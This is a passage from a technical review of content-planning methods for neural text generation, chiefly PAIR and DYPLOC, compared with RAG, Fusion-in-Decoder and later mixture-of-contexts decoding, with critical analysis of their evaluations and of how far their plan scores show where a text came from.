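$$P_C(Y^*) = \frac{P(Y^*)}{Z^*}, \qquad 0 < Z^* \le 1$$

Here $Z^*$ is the product, over all steps, of the probability the model gives to the permitted tokens. Because $Z^*$ is at most 1, a constraint that permits the correct answer $Y^*$ can't make it less likely, but one that excludes $Y^*$ reduces its probability to zero. Nguyen and colleagues tested this on answer formats and reasoning problems, where one answer is correct, whereas an argument has many good versions. Still, an oracle plan always permits the reference, while a predicted plan that misplaces a phrase may exclude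 it and many other good texts.

The keyphrases themselves still came from the reference, so even these scores overstate how PAIR would do in real use.

### What the judges thought

Four judges rated 50 sets of arguments from 1 to 5. "Relevance" includes whether the reply takes the correct side.

| System | Fluency | Coherence | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| BART, unordered keyphrases | 4.63 | 3.28 | 2.79 |
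| PAIR without positions | 4.75 | 3.97 | 3.85 |
| PAIR with positions | 4.46 | 3.76 | 3.79 |

Both versions of PAIR wrote significantly more coherent and relevant text than the baseline. For the EU prompt, the baseline wrote "If the EU is armed forces it has the authority" twice in a row, so it had trouble even combining the phrases into sentences. Hua and Wang don't say which plans they used for this study, but their printed samples closely follow the human writers' order of phrases, which suggests that they used oracle plans.

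The version without positions scored highest on all three traits, but its lead over the version with positions was not statistically significant, and the judges agreed only weakly (0.28 to 0.37). The study therefore doesn't show that positions harm a text or that they help a reader, though they added almost ten points of BLEU-4 on the same task.

To explain the ratings, Hua and Wang parsed the texts into trees of clauses, linked according to which clause supports or elaborates on which. Texts generated with positions had trees similar in depth to those of human writing, while texts generated without positions had more linear trees, with more links between neighbouring clauses. Hua and Wang suggest that readers may find the more linear texts easier to follow, which would account for the ratings.

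This is plausible, but the analysis used oracle plans, and a text whose phrases stand where a human put them will tend to divide into similar clauses. The parser's accuracy figures also come from news articles, and forum arguments may be harder to parse.

In a second test, Hua and Wang checked whether PAIR began sentences with the same connecting words as the matching human sentences. It did better with words for causes and conditions than with words for contrast or addition. Some mismatches were harmless, such as "also" for "further", but in other cases PAIR left the connecting word out. They conclude that controlling content is not enough to capture how sentences relate. The plan in the Trump example, for instance, puts *no evidence* in the third sentence but doesn't record that this sentence should support the second.

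### What forced copying added

To test forced copying directly, Hua and Wang turned it off and left the rest of PAIR unchanged. BART still received the template with the phrases at their positions, but it could move, reword or omit them. The same judges compared the two versions for overall quality on 50 arguments and 50 opinion articles.

| | Preferred forced copying | Preferred no forcing | Ties |
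|---|---|---|---|
| Arguments | 45.3% | 40.0% | 14.7% |
| Opinion articles | 50.0% | 29.3% | 20.7% |

The percentages are consistent with 150 judgments for each kind of text. The result would then be 68 to 60 on arguments, which could easily be chance, and 75 to 44 on opinion articles, which is less likely to be. Hua and Wang report no significance test for either. The judges also gave only an overall preference, so the result can't show whether forcing improved the content but made the text less fluent.

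This is modest evidence for hard copying and against the assumption that forced words must make prose worse. Both versions had a plan, so the evidence applies only to copying added to a plan. PAIR without positions is a less exact comparison because it lacks the positioned template and presumably also the forcing, which depends on positions. Yet it received the highest coherence ratings. The clearest gain for readers came from grouping and ordering the phrases, and tighter control over where they appeared did not raise the ratings further.

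Later experiments with diffusion models also suggest that fixing positions in advance is a weak point. Zhang, Sivakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible-length Text Infilling for Discrete Diffusion Models*, compared a model that predicts the positions of given words and then fixes them with one that can move the words while it writes. Given up to 32 tokens to include, the fixed version kept them all in the right order in 58.6% of outputs on one dataset and 67.1% on another, while the flexible version did so every time. With only one to six keywords, both nearly always succeeded and their BLEU scores were similar. These were short texts, but PAIR's plans, with about 21 phrases per argument, seem closer to the test with up to 32 tokens.

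Han, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Infilling Anchors for Format-Constrained Generation in Diffusion Large Language Models*, found a related problem with markers that separate a model's reasoning from its answer. Markers too close together cut the reasoning short, while markers too far apart led the model to repeat itself. When the model estimated the length first, accuracy on school mathematics problems rose from 14.9% to 46.8%, but accuracy on harder problems did not improve. Without any fixed markers, the base model solved 69.0% of the school problems, though never in the required format.

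A year after PAIR, Hua and colleagues published DYPLOC, which dropped the fixed positions and forced phrases. They cited PAIR as an example of the gap between planning and writing that they wanted to close.

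## Choosing among content items at every word: how DYPLOC works

PAIR used one network to plan and another to write, so errors in the plan carried over into the text. DYPLOC instead chooses content as part of predicting each token. Before each token, a small network scores every content item based on the text so far, and the scores determine how much each item influences that token.

### Filling out the items

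Hua and colleagues give the system a title and an unordered set of content items, one for each sentence of at least five tokens in the human-written text. Each item initially contains Wikipedia entities and *core concepts*, which are mostly verbs and abstract words. Two BART models then add material to the items.

One model takes the title, entities and core concepts as input and predicts more specific concepts. For a post claiming that the September 11 attacks would not have happened under President Al Gore, one item had the entities *Bill Clinton* and *9/11 attacks* and the core concepts *make* and *happen*. The model added the concepts *mistake* and *administration*.

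The other model generates a one-sentence draft claim from the title and entities. Its input doesn't include the concepts. This may be why the fossil fuel item in the climate example has a claim about unreliable coal, even though the item's concepts suggest an industry that paralyzes humanity.

About 77% of content items in forum replies and 39% in newspaper articles get a claim. Hua and colleagues assume that the system is given the information about which ones do. In the experiments, this information comes from a classifier that labelled the human writer's sentences as claims or facts, so it is another part of the oracle plan. The classifier was trained on debate-site and Wikipedia sentences, so it may partly detect style.

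### One token, step by step

The encoder reads each item separately, together with the title. If $x_i$ is the completed item $i$, its summary $h_i$ is the vector that the encoder computes for the item's first token. The program then repeats these steps for every token:

1. BART predicts the next token once per item, each time from the title, that one item and the text so far.
2. The plan-scoring network combines $h_i$ with the decoder's state $s_t$ and computes a number $e_{i,t}$ for each item.
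3. A softmax turns these numbers into plan scores $\pi_{i,t}$, which are positive and sum to one.
4. The program multiplies each item's prediction by its plan score and adds the results.
5. It appends the most probable token to the text, which all the items share.

In symbols, with learned matrices $W_d$ and $W_o$:

$$e_{i,t} = W_o \tanh\big(W_d\,[h_i; s_t]\big) \qquad \pi_{i,t} = \frac{\exp(e_{i,t})}{\sum_k \exp(e_{k,t})}$$

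$$p(y_t \mid y_{<t}) = \sum_i \pi_{i,t}\; p(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x_i)$$

Hua and colleagues call this approach *mixed language models*. The component models are a single BART run on different inputs, and the scoring network adds only 1.2 million parameters to BART's 140 million.

The plan scores determine which content items the text uses and in what order. An item that never gets a high score is effectively left out, and the others appear in the order in which they reach high scores. The system never produces a complete plan in advance, so nobody can inspect the later part of the plan before the text exists.

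### Averaging predictions instead of vectors

Attention averages vectors before it predicts, whereas DYPLOC averages predictions. The difference is easiest to see in the basic attention network that Shen describes, where the averaged vector passes through one matrix and a softmax. Let $p_i(y)$ be the probability of word $y$ if all the attention were on position $i$. Because the weights $w_i$ sum to one, the network's actual prediction works out as:

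$$p(y) \propto \prod_i p_i(y)^{w_i}$$

So averaging the vectors multiplies the predictions, while DYPLOC adds them. Suppose two sources have equal weight. One gives "toll" a probability of 0.4 and the other gives it 0.0001, while both give "problem" 0.02. Adding makes "toll" about ten times as probable as "problem" (0.2 against 0.02). Multiplying makes it about a third as probable (0.006 against 0.02, before rescaling), because a very low probability from one source can cancel out a high one from the other. With averaged vectors, this simple network therefore tends to favor words that are reasonably probable under every source.

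BART has many layers after each averaging step, and its attention can concentrate on one item when that helps, so the formula doesn't describe its behaviour exactly. But the extra layers make it even harder to say how much each item contributed to a word. With a sum, the answer is exact. The share of item $i$ in a word $y$ is:

$$\text{share}_i(y) = \frac{\pi_i\, p_i(y)}{\sum_k \pi_k\, p_k(y)}$$

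### When the plan score and the share disagree

Two examples with invented numbers show how this works. Suppose the only items available from the climate reply are the deaths (a) and the fossil fuel industry (c).

| Word | Item | Plan score | Word's probability given the item | Product | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "toll" | deaths | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.270 | 99% |
| "toll" | industry | 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.002 | 1% |
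| "industry" | deaths | 0.6 | 0.05 | 0.030 | 13% |
| "industry" | industry | 0.4 | 0.50 | 0.200 | 87% |

The probability of "toll" is 0.272, and nearly all of it comes from the item with the high plan score. The probability of "industry" is 0.23, and 87% of it comes from the fossil fuel item, even though the item about deaths has the higher plan score. A reader who looked only at the plan scores would trace "industry" to the wrong item.

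An item's plan score is computed before the word is known, while its share also depends on the word. The two can differ much only when the plan scores are spread across several items. If one item has a plan score of 0.99, another item would have to make the word about 100 times as probable as the first does to supply half of the word's probability.

If every item gives a word the same probability, as may happen with "the", the shares equal the plan scores and don't show where the word came from. Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, found a similar effect in a system that mixes predictions in the same way. The system wrote a quiz clue for "Hemingway" from five Wikipedia passages. The passage that mentions *The Sun Also Rises* had a large share of the word "Sun", and a different passage dominated when the system wrote *A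 Farewell to Arms*. But the shares evened out after the first token of each title. BART could finish both titles without any passages, so by then the passages made little difference. A share therefore shows which component's prediction put a word in the text, but that prediction can also draw on what BART learned in pre-training.

### Why the scorer needs labels

Hua and colleagues train everything in steps 1 to 4 together, with two losses:

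$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{gen}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{plan}}$$

The generation loss $\mathcal{L}_{\text{gen}}$ is the usual negative log-probability of the human-written text under the mixture. The planning loss $\mathcal{L}_{\text{plan}}$ pushes an item's plan score towards 1 for every token of the sentence the item came from, and towards 0 elsewhere. These labels require no extra annotation, because the program made each item from a known sentence. They also train the scorer to stay with one item until the sentence ends, which the mixture formula does not require.

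When Hua and colleagues trained with the generation loss alone, performance fell significantly, though they give no figures. The mathematics suggests a reason. The derivative of the generation loss with respect to an item's raw score is:

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{\text{gen}}}{\partial e_{i,t}} = \pi_{i,t} - \text{share}_{i}(y_t)$$

Training thus moves each plan score towards the item's share of the correct word's probability. If the components all give that word about the same probability, the share is already close to the plan score, and the scorer learns almost nothing. This probably happens often early in training, before BART has learned to use the items, and throughout training for ordinary words.

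Lewis and colleagues had a similar problem with story generation. Their retriever came to choose the same passages whatever the input, the generator learned to ignore them, and the system did no better than plain BART. They suggest that stories may need facts less, or that long outputs give a weaker training signal about which passage was useful. On question answering, their system did learn without passage labels, but it started with a retriever already trained on labelled examples to find passages containing answers.

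The method needs labels, which limits where developers can use it. A newsroom with an archive of articles and separate research notes would first have to work out which note each sentence came from.

### What one item at a time rules out

Each component model receives only one content item. Suppose one item records that Boston scored 105 points and another that Indiana scored 99. "Boston won by 6" requires both numbers, but each component has to predict the margin without the other team's score, and averaging their predictions doesn't calculate the difference.

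The components do share the text already written. If that text includes "Boston scored 105", the component that holds Indiana's 99 has both numbers and could compute the margin. So DYPLOC can combine facts from different items, but only after one of them has appeared in the text. This suits an argument that presents its points in turn better than a sentence that compares two points. In this sense, Hu and colleagues are right to object that DYPLOC doesn't fully account for how items interact.

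The scorer has a similar limit. It computes each raw score from one item and the decoder's state, and the scores are compared only in the softmax. It keeps no record of which items it has used, so the text is its only evidence that a point has already been made. No rule stops it from returning to an item or leaving one out.

The other limit is computation. With ten items, the maximum in these experiments, BART makes ten predictions for every token. Reading the items separately saves some computation, because self-attention requires computation that grows with the square of the input length. Ten items of 40 tokens each involve 16,000 pairs of tokens when the encoder reads them separately and 160,000 when it reads them as one sequence. For a long output, though, the repeated predictions are likely to require more computation than this saves, especially with a model much larger than BART. Hua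 and colleagues also cut the training texts to 200 tokens to fit their hardware, while the average newspaper article in their data has 219 tokens.

### The same mixture in question answering

DYPLOC's formula comes from the retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) of Lewis and colleagues, who used it to answer questions from Wikipedia. A retriever searches 21 million passages of 100 words, and BART makes a prediction from each of the best matches. With $x$ as the question and $z$ as a passage, one version of the system, RAG-Token, mixes the predictions at every token. The other, RAG-Sequence, mixes whole answers:

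$$p_{\text{Token}}(y \mid x) = \prod_t \sum_z p(z \mid x)\, p(y_t \mid x, z, y_{<t})$$

$$p_{\text{Sequence}}(y \mid x) = \sum_z p(z \mid x) \prod_t p(y_t \mid x, z, y_{<t})$$

In both formulas, the weight $p(z \mid x)$ depends on the question and not on the text so far. This works for an answer of a few words, but a long argument would have the same weights in its last sentence as in its first. RAG-Sequence would be even less suitable for an argument because it assumes that one passage explains the whole output, so the passage that best fits the opening counts for more and more as the text grows. DYPLOC's main change was to replace $p(z \mid x)$ with a score recomputed at every token.

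Izacard and Grave (2020), in *Leveraging Passage Retrieval with Generative Models for Open Domain Question Answering*, joined the passages through attention instead. Their system, Fusion-in-Decoder, still encodes each passage separately with the question. The decoder then attends to all the encoded passages at once and makes a single prediction, so it can use two passages for the same word. The table shows the percentage of answers that exactly matched an accepted one.

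| System | Passages at test | Natural Questions | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAG-Token | 15 | 44.1 | 55.2 |
| RAG-Sequence | 50 | 44.5 | 56.8 |
| Fusion-in-Decoder, 220M parameters | 100 | 48.2 | 65.0 |
| Fusion-in-Decoder, 770M parameters | 100 | 51.4 | 67.6 |

Fusion-in-Decoder clearly outperforms RAG, and network size doesn't explain the difference, since its smaller version has about half as many parameters as the BART in RAG. It also kept improving up to 100 passages, while RAG-Token did best with 10 on Natural Questions. This suggests that joined attention is better at gathering evidence from many overlapping passages.

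However, the comparison is not controlled. Fusion-in-Decoder builds on T5, a different pre-trained network from RAG's, and it trained on 100 passages per question, while RAG trained on 5 or 10. When Izacard and Grave trained with only 10 passages and tested with 100, the development score on Natural Questions fell from 46.5 to 42.3. This is slightly below the development scores of 43.5 and 44.0 that Lewis and colleagues report for their two versions of RAG. On TriviaQA the same model scored 61.1, still well ahead of RAG's 54.8 and 55.8. So training on many passages accounts for some of the lead, and perhaps all of it on Natural Questions.

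*Retrieval Augmentation Reduces Hallucination in Conversation* (2021) offers a closer comparison. It tested both designs with the same BART network, a retriever trained as in RAG, and five passages. Judges read about 100 chat responses from each system and marked those with a factual error or muddled ideas.

| System | Responses with false or muddled content |
|---|---|
| BART without passages | 68.2% |
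| RAG-Token | 17.0% |
| RAG-Sequence | 9.6% |
| Fusion-in-Decoder | 7.9% |

With samples this small, the gap between RAG-Token and Fusion-in-Decoder is about as large as chance could produce, and the gap between the last two systems is not meaningful. Overlap scores on a separate test set are consistent with the first gap, though. RAG-Token's responses shared more words with the human response (22.4 against 21.1) but fewer with the passage the human had relied on (22.5 against 29.6). Fusion-in-Decoder's advantage shrank when the systems were given 25 passages, as RAG-Token's error rate rose to 21.5% and Fusion-in-Decoder's to 19.8%.

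RAG-Sequence is also a mixture, so if its error rate really is lower, mixing itself is not the problem. RAG-Token may make errors because it can take each word from a different passage, such as a birth year from one biography and a career from another. DYPLOC can also switch items from one word to the next, but its labels train it to stay with one item for a whole sentence. These tests did not include DYPLOC, and they used short texts in which the passages were alternative sources for the same fact. The items in an argument are supposed to supply different points, so pooling them through joined attention is less useful.

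### Mixtures since 2025

Recent systems apply the same idea to much larger models, mostly without training the models themselves. In *Mixtures of In-Context Learners* (Hong, van Krieken and colleagues, 2025), the items are sets of worked examples that show a model how to do a task. The usual method puts all the examples into one prompt. Hong and colleagues split them into up to 30 sets, run the model once per set and learn a weight for each set. By default they multiply the predictions, as in the attention formula above, instead of adding them.

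With Llama 3 8B, this beat the single prompt on five of seven classification tasks. On detecting offensive tweets, accuracy rose from 76.4% to 81.3%. Much of that gain came from negative weights, which push the answer away from what a misleading set of examples suggests. When Hong and colleagues allowed only positive weights, accuracy fell to 76.1% or lower. DYPLOC's plan scores can't be negative, so it can ignore an unhelpful item but can't push the output away from what that item suggests. The weights in this experiment are the same for every input, so they aren't a plan for a text. Hong and colleagues also list as a limitation that the model must run once per set for every token, and they propose setting most of the weights to zero.

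Corallo and Papotti (2026), in *Parallel Context-of-Experts Decoding for Retrieval Augmented Generation*, return to answering questions from documents. Their method runs a model once for each retrieved document and once with no document. It then adjusts the raw score $s_k(v)$ that the model gives to each token $v$ with document $k$:

$$\hat{s}_k(v) = (1+\beta)\,s_k(v) - \beta\,s_0(v) + \gamma \log r_k$$

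The score without a document, $s_0$, reduces the advantage of tokens the model would have favoured anyway. That advantage was the difficulty with the Hemingway titles. The relevance $r_k$ comes from the retrieval system, and $\beta$ and $\gamma$ set the strength of the two corrections. The program takes the token with the highest adjusted score from any document and adds it to the text that all the runs share. This is hard selection at every token, since the winning score depends on one document.

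The tests used 90 documents, or sets of examples, per question. In the version that Corallo and Papotti compare most closely, the method beat a single prompt containing everything in 11 of 16 combinations of model and task. With Mistral NeMo, accuracy rose from 76% to 81% on Natural Questions and from 64% to 66% on HotpotQA, whose questions need facts from more than one document. In one trace, the model drew first on a document that named a linking person or thing, then on another that held the answer. The shared text connected the two documents, as in the Boston example. Because the system processes the documents in advance, the first token of an answer can appear up to 180 times sooner. This requires about 11 gigabytes of storage for 1,222 short passages.

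Corallo and Papotti also compared three ways of combining the documents:

| Rule | HotpotQA | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Take the single best-supported token | 64 | 85 |
| Weighted sum, as in DYPLOC and RAG | 56 | 87 |
| Weighted product | 46 | 85 |

The rule hardly matters when one document holds the answer. When the answer depends on several, the product does worst, perhaps because a document that lacks the needed fact can give the right word a very low probability, which pulls down the whole product. The sum does better, and choosing one document at a time does best. Corallo and Papotti suggest that this lets the answer draw on different documents at different points, without requiring them to support the same word. The weights here come from retrieval and stay fixed during the answer, so the result may not carry over to a scorer that updates its weights at every token.

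Most of these answers are short. On the one summarization task Corallo and Papotti tested, with Qwen3 8B, the method scored 22.9 against 22.0 for the single prompt, a much smaller gain than on most of the multi-document questions. The method also depends heavily on the retrieval system. Without the relevance term, accuracy with Llama 3.1 8B on Natural Questions fell from 85% to 52%. They propose training language models to read several inputs in parallel and learn which one to use for each token. DYPLOC's plan scorer already does this on a small scale, using sentence labels.

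## What the DYPLOC experiments show, and what plan scores let a reader check

Hua and colleagues tested whether DYPLOC's mixture produces better text than attention does from the same material. DYPLOC's text was better, but DYPLOC was also trained with information that the attention-based system lacked. The researchers then used the plan scores to trace sentences back to items, a benefit DYPLOC could offer even if its prose were no better.

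### Two writing tasks

Hua and colleagues collected 77,245 replies from ChangeMyView and 113,616 opinion articles from the *New York Times*, and held back 1,000 of each for testing. The human-written replies average 142 tokens and yield about seven content items each, and the articles average 219 tokens and about nine items. DYPLOC's outputs averaged between 100 and 135 tokens. Hua and colleagues call this long-form generation, but a text of that length is one or two paragraphs, so the results are weak evidence about outputs of thousands of words.

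The key comparison is with the concatenation baseline, which receives the same completed items. The table gives BLEU-2 scores for three versions of the input. In the main experiment, the input included extra, more specific concepts taken from the reference text. A second experiment used predicted concepts instead. The columns marked "none" show scores for input with only the core concepts.

| System | Replies, oracle | Replies, predicted | Replies, none | Articles, oracle | Articles, predicted | Articles, none |
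|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SentPlanner | 7.78 | 7.84 | – | 7.45 | 7.75 | – |
| Concatenation baseline | 29.11 | 18.06 | 16.71 | 31.06 | 16.20 | 21.44 |
| DYPLOC | 32.60 | 22.84 | 22.39 | 40.63 | 24.54 | 26.94 |

DYPLOC leads by 3.5 points on replies and 9.6 on articles with oracle concepts, and by 4.8 and 8.3 with predicted concepts. It also scores higher on ROUGE-2 and METEOR in all four comparisons.

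The input affects DYPLOC's score more than the method of selection does. When Hua and colleagues trained DYPLOC without concepts, leaving only entities and draft claims, its score fell to 7.80 on replies and 11.32 on articles. That drop is several times larger than the gap between DYPLOC and the baseline.

The predicted concepts were of doubtful value. Compared with using no extra concepts, they raised DYPLOC's score on replies by less than half a point and lowered it on articles. The baseline's score on articles fell further, from 21.44 without extra concepts to 16.20 with predicted ones. A developer choosing the better input for each system would therefore leave them out for articles, which would reduce DYPLOC's lead there from 8.3 points to 5.5. This comparison is still slightly uneven, because the baseline in the "none" columns also lacks the draft claims. The claims seem to matter little,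 though, since removing them from the full DYPLOC lowered its score by only about one point.

### What the judges preferred

For 50 inputs per task, three proficient English speakers rated the outputs from 1 to 5 and ranked them by overall preference. "BART, core items" is the version from the "none" columns.

| Task | System | Grammar | Coherence | Relevance | Richness | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
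| Replies | BART, core items | 4.19 | 3.12 | 3.19 | 2.89 | 25.1% |
| Replies | Concatenation baseline | 4.24 | 3.19 | 3.23 | 3.13 | 30.2% |
| Replies | DYPLOC | 4.26 | 3.35 | 3.35 | 3.28 | 44.7% |
| Articles | BART, core items | 4.38 | 3.82 | 4.20 | 4.01 | 25.2% |
| Articles | Concatenation baseline | 4.48 | 3.99 | 4.30 | 4.14 | 28.9% |
| Articles | DYPLOC | 4.55 | 4.14 | 4.31 | 4.28 | 45.9% |

DYPLOC has the best score in every column. It leads clearly in first choices, although the two plain BART systems together came first in more than half of the rankings. Its lead in ratings is small, about 0.15 points each for coherence and richness. DYPLOC's replies scored 3.35 for coherence, only slightly above 3, which the judges' guidelines define as sentences that connect but with transitions that seem disjointed.

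Under the judges' guidelines, richness means having substantial content, whether or not it is true. The example of a top score includes the statement that "the US health share is less than 1% of GDP". If this refers to health spending, it is badly wrong, since the real figure is roughly a sixth. Relevance means staying close to the title, so a reply could score well on relevance while agreeing with the post it was supposed to oppose.

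In a separate test, the same judges decided whether each of 50 replies conveyed a clear central argument. They said yes for 66.7% of DYPLOC's replies and 61.3% of those by a version without draft claims. Hua and colleagues conclude that the claims help. But if each judge read every reply, the two versions received 100 and 92 yes judgments out of 150, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

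### Does this show that explicit planning beats attention?

The DYPLOC comparison shows that one explicit planner used the content items better than one attention-based model did. A broader conclusion about explicit planning would require a comparison in which only the method of selection differed, and here other things differed too.

The most important difference between DYPLOC and the baseline is the training signal. DYPLOC learned from labels that link every sentence to its item, while the baseline had to work out the links for itself. DYPLOC did much worse without the labels. It may even have fallen below the baseline, but Hua and colleagues published no scores for that version. A fairer test would give the baseline the same labels, for instance by training BART to write the item's number before each sentence. If this closed the gap, the labels would explain DYPLOC's advantage and the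 mixture would be unnecessary.

The items also give DYPLOC an advantage. Both systems benefit from words taken from the reference, but DYPLOC also benefits from having those words grouped by sentence, because it learns to write one sentence from one item. With a writer's real notes, one note may need three sentences, or two notes may belong in the same sentence, and joined attention might then do relatively better. Predicting the extra concepts doesn't remove DYPLOC's advantage, because the grouping stays the same.

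Length is a weaker objection because it can't account for the BLEU result. On replies with oracle concepts, DYPLOC averaged 101 tokens and the baseline 145. A shorter text has fewer chances to contradict itself, which may have helped DYPLOC with the judges, but BLEU penalizes short outputs. If the test replies matched the average length of 142 tokens, the brevity penalty would cut DYPLOC's score by about a third and leave the baseline's unchanged. With predicted concepts, DYPLOC still led clearly even though the lengths were nearly equal, at 118 and 120 tokens on replies and 134 and 135 on articles.

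Although PLANET works through attention, it raised coherence on forum replies by 0.42 points over its own concatenation baseline, compared with 0.16 for DYPLOC. This suggests that a system can gain coherence without choosing among separate items. It doesn't show that PLANET is better, because the studies used different inputs and judges. PLANET was also trained with losses that its baseline lacked, so its study, like DYPLOC's, doesn't isolate the effect of the plan.

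### The missing comparison with copying

Hua and colleagues claim as a contribution that mixed language models overcome a lack of control in systems based on attention or hard copying. The only copying system in their experiments was SentPlanner, from Hua and Wang's *Sentence-Level Content Planning and Style Specification for Neural Text Generation* (2019). SentPlanner selects keyphrases for each sentence, based partly on a running record of those it has already selected. DYPLOC keeps no such record. SentPlanner also selects a style for the sentence, such as a claim or a premise. A recurrent network then generates the text and can copy words from the input with the pointer-generator mechanism.

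SentPlanner combines an explicit plan with copying, and it scored more than 20 points below BART with concatenated items on both tasks in the main experiment. But SentPlanner's network was not pre-trained as a language model, and Hua and colleagues attribute the low scores of such baselines to this. The gap is therefore weak evidence against explicit planning, and DYPLOC's lead over SentPlanner is equally weak evidence against copying.

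The experiments don't test whether DYPLOC gives better control than forced copying, though it may well do so. A useful comparison would have added copying to BART, as PAIR had already done. Two of DYPLOC's three authors had published PAIR the year before, and in its ablation, judges slightly preferred the version that forced phrases into the text.

### One item at a time works as well

To test whether DYPLOC needs its weighted average, Hua and colleagues replaced the plan scores with a weight of 1 for one item and 0 for the rest.

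| Selection | BLEU-2, replies | BLEU-2, articles |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted average | 32.60 | 40.63 |
| Item with the highest plan score | 32.33 | 40.61 |
| Random item | 12.96 | 5.32 |

Using only the top-scoring item (hard selection) instead of the weighted average makes almost no difference. Hua and colleagues explain that one item often scores far above the others, so the average is already close to a single choice. This helps anyone who wants to read the plan, because a sharp plan score seldom points to the wrong item. The result also supports hard selection during generation, but it doesn't show that hard selection would work in training, since the model was trained with the weighted average.

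The random version apparently drew a new item at every token, so BART would have had to switch material in the middle of a sentence, often several times. Hua and colleagues found that the results lacked fluency as well as coherence. This shows that the text depends on which item the program selects. It doesn't show that the scorer orders the items well, because a system that picked items at random but kept each one for a whole sentence might do nearly as well on BLEU-2. Readers could judge whether that system's points still followed from one another, but the study didn't include it.

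### Tracing a sentence to an item

To study how DYPLOC uses its items, Hua and colleagues used plan scores to match items with sentences. A token belongs to an item if that item has the highest plan score for that token and the score is above 0.5. A sentence is *aligned* with an item if every token in the sentence belongs to that item.

The climate reply includes the sentence "The death toll from ensuing CO2 is staggering". If the item about deaths scores above 0.5 at every token, the sentence is aligned with that item. If the item's score drops to 0.45 at "from", the sentence has no alignment, even if the item scores 0.99 at every other token. The rule uses only the scores, not the sentence's wording.

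With predicted concepts, 87.25% of the items for replies and 83.89% of those for articles had at least one aligned sentence. That leaves about one unused item per reply and one or two per article. With oracle concepts, the shares rose to 96.71% and 90.87%. Hua and colleagues conclude that the model uses its input adequately.

These figures come from the model's own plan scores, so they measure how the scorer behaves. The planning loss trains the scorer to give one item a high score throughout a sentence, so a high figure partly confirms that the training worked. An item counts as used even if the aligned sentence BART wrote conveys none of its content. The baseline has no plan scores, so the rule can't produce a figure for it. Hua and colleagues suggest that better use of the items explains why judges found DYPLOC's text richer, but they have no measurement showing that the baseline used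 fewer items. People could measure this by marking which items each text conveys.

### Using an item and stating it correctly

In one sample, DYPLOC used words from its plan but reversed what the human writer probably meant. The post argued that all police in the UK should carry guns and tasers. One item in the plan had the entity *Police* and the concepts *function, prevent, idea, force, literally, crime, military, founding*. It also had the entity *Alternative_rock*, presumably because the program that links words to Wikipedia linked "alternative" to the wrong page. The human writer was probably recalling a traditional principle of British policing, that the police exist to prevent crime as an alternative to military force. DYPLOC's output said that the police were founded as "an alternative to preventing crime, and as such, as a military force".

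The sentence contains nearly every word of the item but reverses its likely meaning. A plan score of 0.99 would correctly identify the source but would not reveal the error. DYPLOC's list of concepts doesn't record how they relate, so BART had to supply the relations.

The scores don't show which details the model added, either. For a letter about the rescue of a hedge fund, one item had only the entity *Chairman* and the concepts *trust, vice, international*. DYPLOC ended the letter with the signature of a vice chairman at "Prudential International", complete with a full name, a city and a date. The item accounts for the job title and the word "International". The rest must have come from elsewhere, perhaps from patterns BART had learned in training, but a reader who traced the signature to that item might think the whole signature had a source.

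In a small study, Hua and colleagues took one sentence from each of 50 outputs, choosing sentences aligned with an item that had a draft claim. Four judges decided whether each sentence followed from its claim. The sentence followed from the claim in 49.06% of cases and contradicted it in 3.77%. In the remaining 47.17%, the claim neither supported the sentence nor ruled it out. These percentages fit 53 cases rather than 50, perhaps because the researchers also counted three practice examples. With so few cases, the true rate of entailment could plausibly be anywhere from about 36% to 62%.

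Contradictions were rare, and most involved attitudes that the text only implied. For example, a claim that journalists are the most responsible for a problem led to a sentence praising media coverage. The large neutral group is harder to interpret. The claim generator never saw the item's concepts, so a claim may not fit the rest of its item, and a sentence that follows the concepts may then have little to do with the claim. Some neutral sentences are therefore reasonable outputs for an inconsistent item. Still, about half the time, a person who approved a claim would not have found it in the text.

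A sentence can accurately express its planned claim and still be false, because a model wrote the claim. *Exploration of Plan-Guided Summarization for Narrative Texts* (2025) found this problem in small language models that plan a summary before writing it. The summaries agreed fairly well with their plans, but the plans contained invented material. Replacing them with better plans written by Claude improved the summaries but only partly fixed the errors.

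In the dissertation *Towards Controllable Neural Generation of Arguments*, Hua (2021) calls DYPLOC's selection "easily interpretable", which is a fair description of the selection. Hua also acknowledges that the dissertation's systems are insensitive to numbers and rare names, which would be a serious problem in financial or legal reports.

### How plan scores differ from citations

Current systems that answer from documents often cite their sources, but with a different weakness: a citation can be correct without being faithful. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) calls a citation correct if the document supports the statement, and faithful if the document also influenced what the model wrote. If a model answers "Berlin" from memory when asked for the capital of Germany, and then cites a document that happens to agree, the citation is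 correct but unfaithful.

To look for this, they took short phrases that Command R+, a model trained to cite its sources, had supported with a citation. They pasted each phrase into a different document and asked the question again. A bare phrase such as "Emperor penguin" supports no claim, so the model had no good reason to cite the altered document. When the phrase reappeared in the new answer, the model cited the altered document 12% of the time if that document was random, 57% if it was relevant but previously uncited, and 55% if the model had cited it for something else. The 57% comes from documents designed to attract false citations, so the rate in ordinary answers may be lower, although the abstract presents the figure as a share of citations that lack faithfulness.

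DYPLOC uses its plan scores to produce each word, so it can't add a source afterwards. If an item has a score of 0.99, nearly all of the prediction was computed with that item as input. This is an advantage over a citation that the model writes as part of its answer. But BART can also rely on its pre-training, so an item can have a high plan score even when its content makes no difference to the word.

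### Measuring what an item contributes

Removing the item gives a better measure of its influence. *ContextCite* (2024) does this for ordinary language models by deleting sources from the input and measuring how much less probable the original response becomes. A large drop in probability means the response depended on the deleted source. The same method would work for the concatenation baseline, so researchers could compare how strongly each system relies on its items without using DYPLOC's own scores.

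For DYPLOC, the effect on a single word depends only on the item's plan score and its share of the word's probability. If the program deletes item $i$, keeps the text so far and leaves the other raw scores unchanged, the remaining plan scores grow in proportion until they sum to one. With $p_{-i}$ as the new prediction:

$$\log\frac{p(y)}{p_{-i}(y)} = \log\frac{1-\pi_i}{1-\text{share}_i(y)}$$

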